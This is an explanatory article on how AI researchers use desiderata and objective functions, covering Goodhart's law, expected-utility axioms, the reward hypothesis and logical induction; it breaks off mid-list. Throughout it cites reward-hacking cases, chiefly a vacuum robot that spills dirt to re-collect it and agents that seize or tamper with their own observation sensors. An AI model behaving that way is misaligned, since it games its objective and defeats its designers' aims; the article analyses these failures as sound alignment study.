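# Desiderata and objective functions as ways of judging AI solutions and problem formulations

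## What desiderata and objective functions are

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a desideratum (plural desiderata) is a property that researchers want a solution, a definition or a mathematical statement of a problem to have. They use it to accept, reject or compare candidates. An objective function assigns a number to every outcome or behaviour, and an agent or training process tries to maximise that number, or minimise it if it measures loss. Examples include utility functions in economics, reward functions in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by a score) and the losses used to train language models.

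Both ideas matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in both theory and practice is built on human preferences, often called "reward" or "utility". Much of the work therefore produces an objective function. Researchers cannot use the function's own output to judge whether it is a good one, because any function gives its highest score to whatever maximises it. They judge it against desiderata instead.

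### A test and a score

Take a robot vacuum cleaner that can drive, suck up dirt and empty its container. Its owner wants a clean floor.

A desideratum is a test D(x) that a person applies to a candidate x, here a design for the robot. D(x) = 1 if the design has the desired property and 0 if it doesn't. Two examples are "finds its way back to the charger" and "leaves the floor clean". Some desiderata come in degrees, so they can rank candidates on one property, such as quietness, but not overall.

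An objective function U(o) takes an outcome o and returns a number. The agent cannot be sure which outcome an action a will bring, so it weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected value:

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose the designer sets U to the grams of dirt collected. The kitchen has a 50% chance of holding 40 grams and otherwise holds none, so the robot can expect to collect 20 grams there. The hall certainly holds 15. The robot goes to the kitchen, as it should. Now suppose its container already holds 30 grams. If the robot empties the container on the carpet and sucks the dirt up again, it collects a certain 30 grams, which beats both rooms, and it can then do the same again. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, use this example and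 conclude that the requirement should concern the cleanliness of the floor. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, give an older version in a footnote, where the agent brings in a load of fresh dirt each morning. They add that the cleanliness of a floor is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt, which partly explains why a designer would pick the wrong quantity.

A person uses D to judge a candidate, while an agent, or the process that trains it, works to raise U. The distinction isn't sharp, because people also judge with numbers. Russell and Norvig define a "performance measure" as a standard of success that outside observers set and that the agent need not contain, as when a calculator's square-root program scores well on accuracy without representing accuracy internally. They then define an ideal rational agent as one that takes whatever action it can expect to maximise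 the measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows, which makes the observers' standard the agent's objective.

Another difference is that D applies to designs, theories, definitions and objective functions themselves, while U applies to what happens on the floor. D only determines whether something passes, so several designs can pass and nobody has to decide which is best. U ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs the designer never thought about.

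Desiderata may conflict. The owner of a vacuum cleaner can want both strong suction and near silence, and keep both on the list while looking for a design that has them. In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) wanted rules for an imaginary robot that reasons about uncertain propositions. He called his starting requirements desiderata rather than axioms because they assert nothing as true and only state goals that seem desirable. He left it to mathematical analysis to determine whether anything can meet them all, and whether only one thing can. His desiderata are that plausibilities be real numbers, that they move in the direction common sense expects, and that the reasoning be consistent. He argued that only the rules of probability theory satisfy all three. Other lists of desiderata can be satisfied in many ways, or not at all, and a proof that nothing can satisfy a list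 (an impossibility result) is itself a finding about the problem.

A list of desiderata can also be incomplete, and its author can add to it when a new candidate shows that something is missing. An objective function gives zero weight to anything it omits, so if a designer leaves noise out of U, two candidates that differ only in noise get the same score.

Mistakes in desiderata and objective functions also have different effects. A wrong desideratum leads a person to accept a bad design or reject a good one, which may be harmful, but the design does not change in response. When an objective function is wrong, the robot still searches its options for the highest score, and options where the grams collected don't reflect cleanliness can score very high. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone really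 wants) tends to stop tracking the real aim once someone optimises the proxy.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) represent the goal G and the proxy M as functions that assign a number to each state of the world, and distinguish four ways the two can diverge.

- Regressional: whoever picks the highest M also picks the largest errors in M. The robot run with the heaviest haul is partly the run with the luckiest weighing.
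- Extremal: extreme values of M occur in unusual states, where the old relation between M and G fails. A house that yields ten kilograms of dirt a day is not a clean house.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link, as when a technician drops a stone into the container.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals causes the break. The robot's spilling belongs here.

The regressional and extremal effects appear even in their basic model, where a regulator doesn't maximise anything and only admits states in which M is at least some threshold c. Because this is a pass-or-fail test, desiderata are subject to the same effects. A buyer who screens ten thousand designs for "collects 500 grams a day" is selecting strongly on that test, and some of the designs that pass may be spillers.

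### Three tasks

The word "good" does duty in three different tasks, and they call for different evidence.

One task is to judge a solution to a fixed formal problem. Someone has already stated mathematically what the robot must do, and we check whether a design does it. *Defining a Solution*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes several kinds of solution. An optimal solution is the best by some measure, such as taking out as much trash as possible. A satisficing solution only has to be adequate, such as taking out three items. An approximately optimal solution comes close to the best, say within 10 per cent. A probable solution is likely to be a solution, as when the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that it has picked up its three items.

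Judging whether the formal problem captures the informal one is harder. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that justified confidence in a system requires a precise understanding of both the problem it is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They use the example of chess, where a programmer needs a definition of checkmate and a description of the game as a tree of moves to search. Without the tree, there is little reason to trust any practical shortcut. Similarly, a utility function does not fully specify what an intelligent agent should do. Somebody must also specify which possible worlds the agent might face, how much weight each one carries, and how to score them.

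Soares and Fallenstein apply this to a measure of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by how well it maximises a reward that depends on its observations. They call the measure insightful and say it is the type of formalisation they are looking for, but they object that the top scorers would probably be agents that seize control of their own observation channel. A vacuum cleaner scored by its dirt sensor could likewise tamper with the sensor. Soares and Fallenstein are testing the definition by asking which agents would score highest under it and whether anyone wanted such agents.

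The proper role of an objective function is to guide the agent's own choice of actions. Whether a choice is rational depends on its expected result, not its actual one. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner. Crossing was still rational. By the same reasoning, the robot that drove to the kitchen and found it already clean made no error.

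The spilling robot shows why these tasks need separate treatment. It chooses its actions well, and may even be an optimal solution to the problem of collecting the most dirt. The fault lies entirely in the formal problem, so better planning would not remove it and would make the robot spill dirt sooner.

### Verifying the robot and validating its specification

Engineers distinguish verification from validity. Russell and colleagues phrase the verification question as "Did I build the system right?" and the validity question as "Did I build the right system?" A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ."

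Let φ be the statement that the robot has power, a working motor and 30 grams of dirt within reach, and let ψ be the statement that it collects at least 500 grams in an eight-hour shift. If the robot repeatedly sucks up the 30 grams and spills them, taking two minutes each round, it passes 500 grams in the seventeenth round, after about 34 minutes. The theorem is true and the arithmetic is easy to check, but the floor ends no cleaner than it was after the first two minutes.

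Russell and colleagues point to two ways a verified system can disappoint: φ may be false in the real world, or the system may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways nobody wants. A proof of "if φ then ψ" protects against neither. Proving that ψ is the right requirement would take a theorem of the form "if ψ, then the behaviour is desirable", and they observe that nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to prove it with. Even with such a definition, the theorem would show only that ψ agrees with it, and the definition itself could be wrong.

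Work on the logic of philosophical arguments has the same limit. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) use theorem-proving software to find formal versions of sentences from such arguments. They concede that no mechanical procedure can check a formal theory against a conception that is tacit and fuzzy. But the software can derive what follows from a formalisation, and they judge a proposed reading of a sentence partly by whether the argument around it comes out valid. We can test a specification for the robot the same way. A computer lists behaviours that satisfy ψ, and a person sees that one of them, spilling, is unacceptable. One such case is enough to reject ψ, whereas many harmless cases raise confidence in it but don't prove it right.

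### Carnap's criteria

Philosophers studied how to make vague concepts exact before AI researchers needed to do it. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap described explication as turning "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He proposed four desiderata for the exact concept, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out.

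- Similarity: the new concept keeps many of the intended uses of the old one.
- Exactness: it belongs, where possible, to a clear and exact language.
- Fruitfulness: it is useful in theory, for instance in stating general laws.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do well on the rest, the simplest is preferable.

"Grams of dirt collected" is a precise and simple replacement for "how clean the robot gets the floor". The two measures give roughly similar results in a house where nobody spills anything on purpose, and differ only when the robot itself spills dirt so that it can collect more. "Grams of dirt left on each square metre at six o'clock" is closer to the original but harder to measure.

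Carnap did not claim that the list was complete, or that its criteria were necessary or sufficient. The other criteria can outweigh similarity. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the ordinary word had covered them, because the narrower concept was more useful in their research. Carnap ranked simplicity last but assigned no weights to the criteria. On this approach, a vague concept has no single correct replacement, only ones that suit a given purpose better or worse.

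Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem where it was. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when someone states them more exactly. His reply is persuasive when the ordinary concept is muddled. "Clean floor" has vague boundaries but is not muddled, so an owner who is given "dirt collected" instead can rightly complain, as Strawson did, that the subject has been changed.

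### How researchers justify a desideratum

A desideratum needs support of its own, and researchers offer four kinds.

Intuitions about cases are the most common source of desiderata. Nearly everyone agrees that a robot which spills 30 grams of dirt and picks it up has not cleaned anything, so a measure of cleaning should give it no credit. Jaynes appeals to something similar when he picks requirements that a rational person would want to obey on finding that they had broken them. But intuitions that each look harmless can still conflict. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that a few plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's explanation was that some of the assumptions suited one concept of confirmation and some suited another. Evidence E may make hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E) exceeds some high threshold,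 or it may only make H more probable than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 per cent to 10 per cent confirms it only in the second sense. So when intuitive desiderata conflict, they may be describing two different things.

Arguments from exploitability are meant to support a desideratum without relying on intuitions about cases, by showing that anyone who violates it can suffer a guaranteed loss. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the kitchen being dirty and also 0.6 to its being clean, and bets at those rates. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the kitchen is dirty and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is clean, so it spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. Carnap used this connection to justify the axioms of probability, interpreting probabilities as fair betting rates, according to the Stanford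 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. Related arguments support the axioms from which economists derive utility functions. How strong these arguments are depends on whether the agent will ever meet a person or a series of choices that can cause the loss.

The intended use can also support a desideratum. Jaynes's demand that plausibilities be real numbers rests largely on his robot's need to store them in some physical quantity, such as a voltage. Russell and colleagues cite an argument by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that it matters how much computation a moral standard requires, because a machine in a dangerous situation may need an approximation that requires less. Such support may not carry over to a new use, since a standard that suits a vacuum cleaner may be far too loose for a surgical robot.

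Finally, a desideratum may follow from a deeper criterion. "Never empty the container indoors" roughly follows from "leave the floor clean", and it stops applying where emptying the container wouldn't dirty the floor, such as over a dustbin. *Desiderata for decision theory* uses the criterion that a decision procedure is good if an agent using it gets highly valued outcomes in as many settings as possible. It also states that either theorems identifying optimal agents or impossibility results would count as success. Deriving a desideratum this way makes it easier to defend and qualify, but the deeper criterion must then be justified by intuition, exploitability or use.

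### Adding desiderata up

With several desiderata in hand, it is tempting to give each a weight and add:

V(x) = w₁D₁(x) + w₂D₂(x) + … + wₙDₙ(x).

V is an objective function that takes candidate designs as inputs, and a computer can search for the design that maximises it. The weights make the trade-offs explicit, so others can dispute them, and a numerical score lets a designer settle for a design close to the best.

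*The Vacuum World*, a simulation written in Lisp, scores cleaning robots on a small grid in this style, but uses counts instead of yes-or-no tests. A robot earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums, loses one point for each step, and loses 1,000 if it does not return home. The program counts the dirt inside the robot, so a robot can't gain points by spilling dirt and collecting it again, but it could still gain points by fetching new dirt from elsewhere.

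The sum lets a robot make up for failing one desideratum by doing well on another. Suppose that one robot collects four pieces of dirt in 40 steps and comes home, for 400 − 40 = 360 points. Another collects fifteen pieces in 40 steps but gets stranded, and still scores higher, with 1,500 − 40 − 1,000 = 460 points. If coming home was a condition that every acceptable robot had to meet, the sum no longer enforces it, because ten extra pieces of dirt offset the penalty for getting stranded. A much larger penalty would enforce the condition on this grid, but the designer would have to work out how large, and work it out again for a bigger grid.

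The sum also removes incomparability. An owner may be unable to rank a quiet, slow robot against a loud, quick one, and keep both in consideration. V must give one a higher score or score them equally. A tie differs from incomparability because a slightly longer battery life in one robot would break the tie, but it may leave an owner who finds the two incomparable as undecided as before.

An objective function is also harder to revise than a list of desiderata. When a researcher finds a bad desideratum on a list, they can remove it and readmit the candidates that failed only on it. Removing a term from V can change the ranking of all the candidates, and the total scores alone do not show which ones had lost because of that term. If designers have already trained a robot to maximise V, the term's old weight has shaped its behaviour, and they will have to retrain it.

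## Expected utility: an objective function justified by axioms

The vacuum cleaner's formula for expected value assumed that an agent's aims fit into one number per outcome and that the agent should weight those numbers by probability. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived both assumptions from four conditions on preferences, known as axioms. The axioms serve as desiderata for a rational agent's preferences, and the utility function follows from them.

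### The axioms and the theorem

The preferences concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the axioms in roughly this form:

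- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any lottery C and any p above 0 and below 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* with two equally biased coins. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however biased the coins are, because they differ only in what they give on heads.

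According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. The functions that represent the same preferences in this way are exactly those of the form au + b, with a > 0.

Suppose an agent likes a week in the mountains best and a week at the office least, with a week at home in between. Set u(mountains) = 1 and u(office) = 0. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between the mountains and the office is exactly as good to the agent as a week at home. Suppose that gamble gives a 70% chance of the mountains and a 30% chance of the office. Then u(home) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If a week with relatives is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the mountains and a 60% chance of the office, its utility is 0.4.

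These answers also determine a preference that the agent was not asked about. A fair coin toss between home and the office has expected utility 0.35, so the agent should prefer the relatives. The independence axiom lets us replace "home" in the coin toss with the gamble that the agent finds equally good, which turns the toss into a 35% chance of the mountains. The agent finds the relatives as good as a 40% chance of the mountains.

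Replacing u with 100u + 20 gives 120 for the mountains, 90 for home, 60 for the relatives and 20 for the office. The coin toss now scores 55, which is still less than the 60 for the relatives. Squaring the original numbers also keeps the four weeks in the same order, but it would give the toss 0.245 and the relatives 0.16, which reverses the choice. The utilities therefore represent preferences between gambles as well as the order of the weeks. They don't show that home is "70% as good as the mountains", since the second scale would make it 75%.

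### What does not follow from the theorem

An agent can satisfy the axioms without computing or storing a utility function, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences. Even an agent that chooses its holidays by habit could satisfy them.

The axioms can justify using some utility function, but they don't show which one is good to give a machine. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and derived u. A designer usually writes u first and builds an agent to maximise its expected value, and such an agent satisfies all four axioms whatever u is. The robot that spills dirt to collect it again has complete, transitive, independent and continuous preferences over grams collected, so the axioms cannot help a designer choose between grams of dirt and cleanliness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related point that coherence alone is uninformative.

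Even the test of coherence depends on how we describe outcomes. A person who seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A may distinguish "A" from "A when I could have had C", and then there is no cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that without limits on such distinctions any sequence of choices would count as rational. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That limit seems sensible, but to apply it someone must first judge what an agent may reasonably care about.

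### Money pumps

The best-known argument that preferences should obey the axioms is the money pump, in which an agent knowingly ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's opening example is a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank outweighs the $500 difference in salary, but prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference outweighs rank. Starting from A, the dean swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, charging $20 each time, so the candidate ends up with A again but $60 poorer.

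A candidate who foresees all three offers can escape. At the last step they would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B leads to A minus a fee, which they like less than C. They therefore stop at C. Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers. The dean first proposes that the candidate pay a small fee to keep A and end the negotiation. If the candidate refuses, he offers B, and if they refuse again, he offers C. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that they would take C over A at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus a fee and B. If the fee is small enough, they pay it, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

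Foresight therefore doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences. But cycles are only one way to violate transitivity. An agent might be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet strictly prefer A to C. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump doesn't work in such cases, and that Gustafsson had to extend it by replacing the alternatives with lotteries. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. Dutch books, which are guaranteed betting losses like the robot's, can't supply the missing argument because, as *There are no coherence theorems* observes, they constrain beliefs, not preferences.

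### Objections to completeness

Completeness is the axiom that has drawn the most doubt. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the usual defence, that people in the end make choices, but also lists economists who reject completeness as a requirement of rationality, including Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley. The defence is weak because a person who must pick between two careers will pick one whether or not they have ranked them.

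A money pump for completeness would start with an agent that prefers A to A⁻, which is A with a small loss, and cannot rank B against either. The agent may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then swap B for A⁻, since it doesn't prefer B to A⁻. It ends up with something worse than it started with. Unlike the cyclic preferences of the candidate, however, this agent's preferences permit the swaps without requiring them.

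The agent can also follow a policy of refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. After trading A for B, it turns down A⁻ and keeps B. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a choice rule by Petersen (2023) that makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps. The paper also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rest on completeness, so rejecting completeness would undermine those arguments too.

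The dispute is about whether an agent's past may affect which options are rational for it now. Gustafsson assumes that the rational status of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent at B that refuses A⁻ because it once held A breaks this principle, since another agent at B with the same preferences but a different history could accept A⁻. Gustafsson argues separately against agents who stick to earlier plans in this way. But a machine can easily remember what it has given up, and the policy never requires it to choose something it likes less. That makes the case for completeness much weaker than the case against cycles. Some researchers even want machines to have incomplete preferences, as part of a proposal for agents that let people shut them down.

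Giving up completeness causes a problem elsewhere. A common replacement gives an agent several utility functions, and the agent prefers one lottery to another when the first has higher expected utility under every function. An agent might value apples and oranges but be unable to trade one off against the other. A coin toss that pays either 20 apples or 20 oranges has an expected payout of 10 of each, so on this approach the agent prefers it to a basket of nine apples and nine oranges. Yet the agent prefers neither possible result of the toss to the basket. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with a principle that rules out such cases.

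Data collection can impose completeness without anyone defending it as an assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for aligning AI systems generally have to choose one of the options and cannot report that they find them incomparable. The resulting ranking may reflect the design of the questionnaire more than the respondents' preferences.

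### Objections to independence and continuity

The economist Maurice Allais published the classic counterexample to independence in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates independence. Defenders of the axiom argue that the shared 89% chance is irrelevant to the choice, while critics argue that certainty has value in itself.

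Goals with limits raise a more practical difficulty. Suppose the owner of a self-driving taxi wants as many trips as possible while keeping expected energy use within a budget. Plan A makes one trip and uses exactly the budget. Plan B makes four trips and goes one unit over. Plan C makes no trips and stays one unit under. The owner prefers A to B because B exceeds the budget. But a fair coin toss between B and C averages two trips and meets the budget exactly, while a toss between A and C averages only half a trip, so the owner prefers the toss between B and C. Mixing in C has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and another that violates continuity.

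Including energy in the taxi's utility does not remove the problem. If a unit of energy counts as much as two trips, B scores 4 − 2 = 2 and C scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the taxi is indifferent between them and may choose B every day. If energy counts for less, the taxi always chooses B, and if it counts for more, the taxi never does. No weight on energy makes it alternate as the owner wants. Whether this counts against the axiom depends on what the budget represents. If it represents a battery, an average is the wrong limit, because the taxi will strand its passengers on the days it follows B. If it represents a monthly bill, limiting the average is reasonable, and the owner has a sensible goal that expected utility cannot represent.

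Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Shakerinava and colleagues make this precise with an axiom they call Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive probability of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility function, but with lists of numbers as its values. The agent compares the first entries and looks at the second only to break a tie. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side to reduce the risk on the other, and pursues reward only where both sides are equally safe. Such an agent would give up any amount of reward to reduce the risk by one in a billion, so a taxi with these preferences would never leave the garage, which few owners would want.

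### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, called a reward, at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which conditions must hold for the hypothesis to be true.

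They represent a goal as preferences over lotteries of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They also assume that one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the agent always likes the histories it produces at least as much. Under these assumptions, the four axioms are already enough to guarantee a reward of some kind. If the reward for a step t after a history h is the utility that the step adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h), the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the agent, or whoever hands out the reward, may then have to remember the whole history.

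Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the step t followed by A. For every step t there must be a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

The five axioms hold if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Putting the same step t in front of two continuations A and B therefore multiplies the gap between their utilities by γ(t). For example, if r(t) = 1, γ(t) = 0.9, u(A) = 10 and u(B) = 0, adding the step changes the utilities to 10 and 1, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 9.

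Discounting can weaken or erase a preference but can't reverse it, so someone who likes curry better than pasta, but prefers pasta for dinner after curry for lunch, violates the fifth axiom. Wanting variety is not irrational, though. A defence of the first four axioms does not extend to the fifth, whose support comes from its intended use, which is to give the agent a reward it can compute from its latest experience.

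### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks of this kind. They let a designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. In one example, there are two states with the same two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state.

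Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. The value of a policy is then a sum x + y, where x depends only on its action in the first state and y only on its action in the second. Write V₁₂ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Then

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁) = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If the two acceptable policies both have the highest possible value, the two unacceptable ones must have it too. Even if the acceptable policies can differ slightly in value, they cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails in a similar way, because the reward for moving north in one square cannot depend on what the agent does in the next.

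Such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly using environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may depend on the environments. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it works only when the environment is known. They prove that even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

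Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to the fifth axiom, since the agent's first action reverses which second action is better. Adding memory to the state can fix this. If the state includes the direction of the first move, a Markov reward can penalise any change of direction. A reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress and outputs rewards, adds such memory systematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes one for a mining task, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent brings gold to the marketplace and 1.1 if it brings platinum. The paper extends reward machines to represent noisy rewards, which ordinary ones cannot do.

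Another repair uses several rewards at once. In the two-state task, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another could count uses of action 2, with at least one use of each required per round. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional reward. The two requirements in the example are pass-or-fail tests, so together they are closer to a list of desiderata than to a score.

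### *Three Dogmas* and its successors

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, even if the axioms don't suit it. Completeness excludes goals that involve incomparable values, such as happiness and justice, and independence excludes some attitudes to risk. Abel et al. propose being open to other ways of describing goals, without abandoning reward.

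Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argue that living things violate its axioms. They argue against completeness by observing that organisms in different niches cannot be ranked, since grass is not better or worse than grasshoppers. This shows that evolution has no overall ranking of organisms, but the axiom concerns one agent's preferences over its own histories, and a grasshopper's preferences might be complete. Their case against independence is stronger. An animal that must gather food while keeping risk within a survivable limit has a goal of the same form as the taxi's, and its best policy may be to forage with probability one half. Under any scalar reward, by contrast, some deterministic policy would do at least as well.

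In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho, who also co-wrote *Three Dogmas*, treat reward as a language for expressing goals, with preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, just as 0.7 and 90 could both stand for a week at home. Different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, and a small change to one can alter its meaning. For example, a runner training for a marathon might reward herself for each day she runs faster than the day before. If she loses no reward for slowing down, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up for ever, which is the spilling robot's trick. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that extra rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour only if they take the form of a difference in "potential" between states, so that backsliding loses the reward that progress earned.

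Abel and Ho then compare goal languages by what they can express and by what they make easy to compute. Markov reward does well on computation because an agent can calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow. Average reward, constraints, lexicographic priorities and satisficing can express more than Markov reward, but Abel and Ho list the computational advantages of satisficing as unknown.

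## Logical uncertainty: seventeen desiderata and one criterion

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities as well as utilities. The usual laws of probability work well for coin tosses, but they don't allow the agent to be unsure about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists seventeen desiderata for a reasoner that is unsure about claims it has neither proved nor disproved. It then states a single criterion, based on a stock market, from which ten of the seventeen follow.

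### Why the laws of probability are not enough

Suppose we know exactly what program a computer is running but not what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss that we didn't see, our uncertainty is empirical. Thinking harder won't help, but once we see the coin, we can update our beliefs using Bayes' theorem. We may instead know the input but not have done the calculation, for instance because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. This uncertainty is logical, and thinking alone can and should change our beliefs.

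Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give φ a probability of 10%, but this violates the laws of probability, which require that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so every claim implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and the reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0. A reasoner that obeys the laws must therefore already know every digit of π and every theorem.

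The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. The philosopher Ian Hacking and others later proposed requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but leaves open what probability to assign before the proof. In 1995, for example, Olivier Ramaré proved that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to become more confident in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The relaxed laws don't determine how much more confident they should have been.

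### The seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a major obstacle in this field is not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers therefore list properties that a good reasoner intuitively should have, then look for connections and conflicts among them. The numbering below follows the 2016 list.

Three desiderata concern computation. A program should be able to carry out the method, even if it has to keep improving its answers forever (1, computability). This rules out a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, which is otherwise attractive but uses probabilities that no program can even approximate. The method should also be efficient enough to use in practice (14), and it should be able to concentrate on claims that matter for a decision (15). The last desideratum goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked in 1967 for a probability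 theory that accounted for the effort of thinking.

Another group of desiderata concerns consistency. The logician Haim Gaifman gave the first formal statement of coherence in 1964. Coherence in the limit (2) requires that the probabilities the reasoner approaches, given unlimited time, obey the ordinary laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. This is a weak demand by itself, because a reasoner could give 100% to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until it finished running the program. Approximate coherence (3), which Good and Hacking each proposed in some form, constrains the reasoner before then. Once it knows that two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. Conditional probabilities should approximately satisfy Bayes' theorem (9), and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the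 reasoner in practice (12).

Several desiderata are about learning from examples.

- Statistical patterns (4): without better information, a claim should get the probability at which similar claims are true, such as 10% for "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large. Savage raised this one too.
- Calibration (5): of the claims to which the reasoner gives 30%, about 30% should be true.
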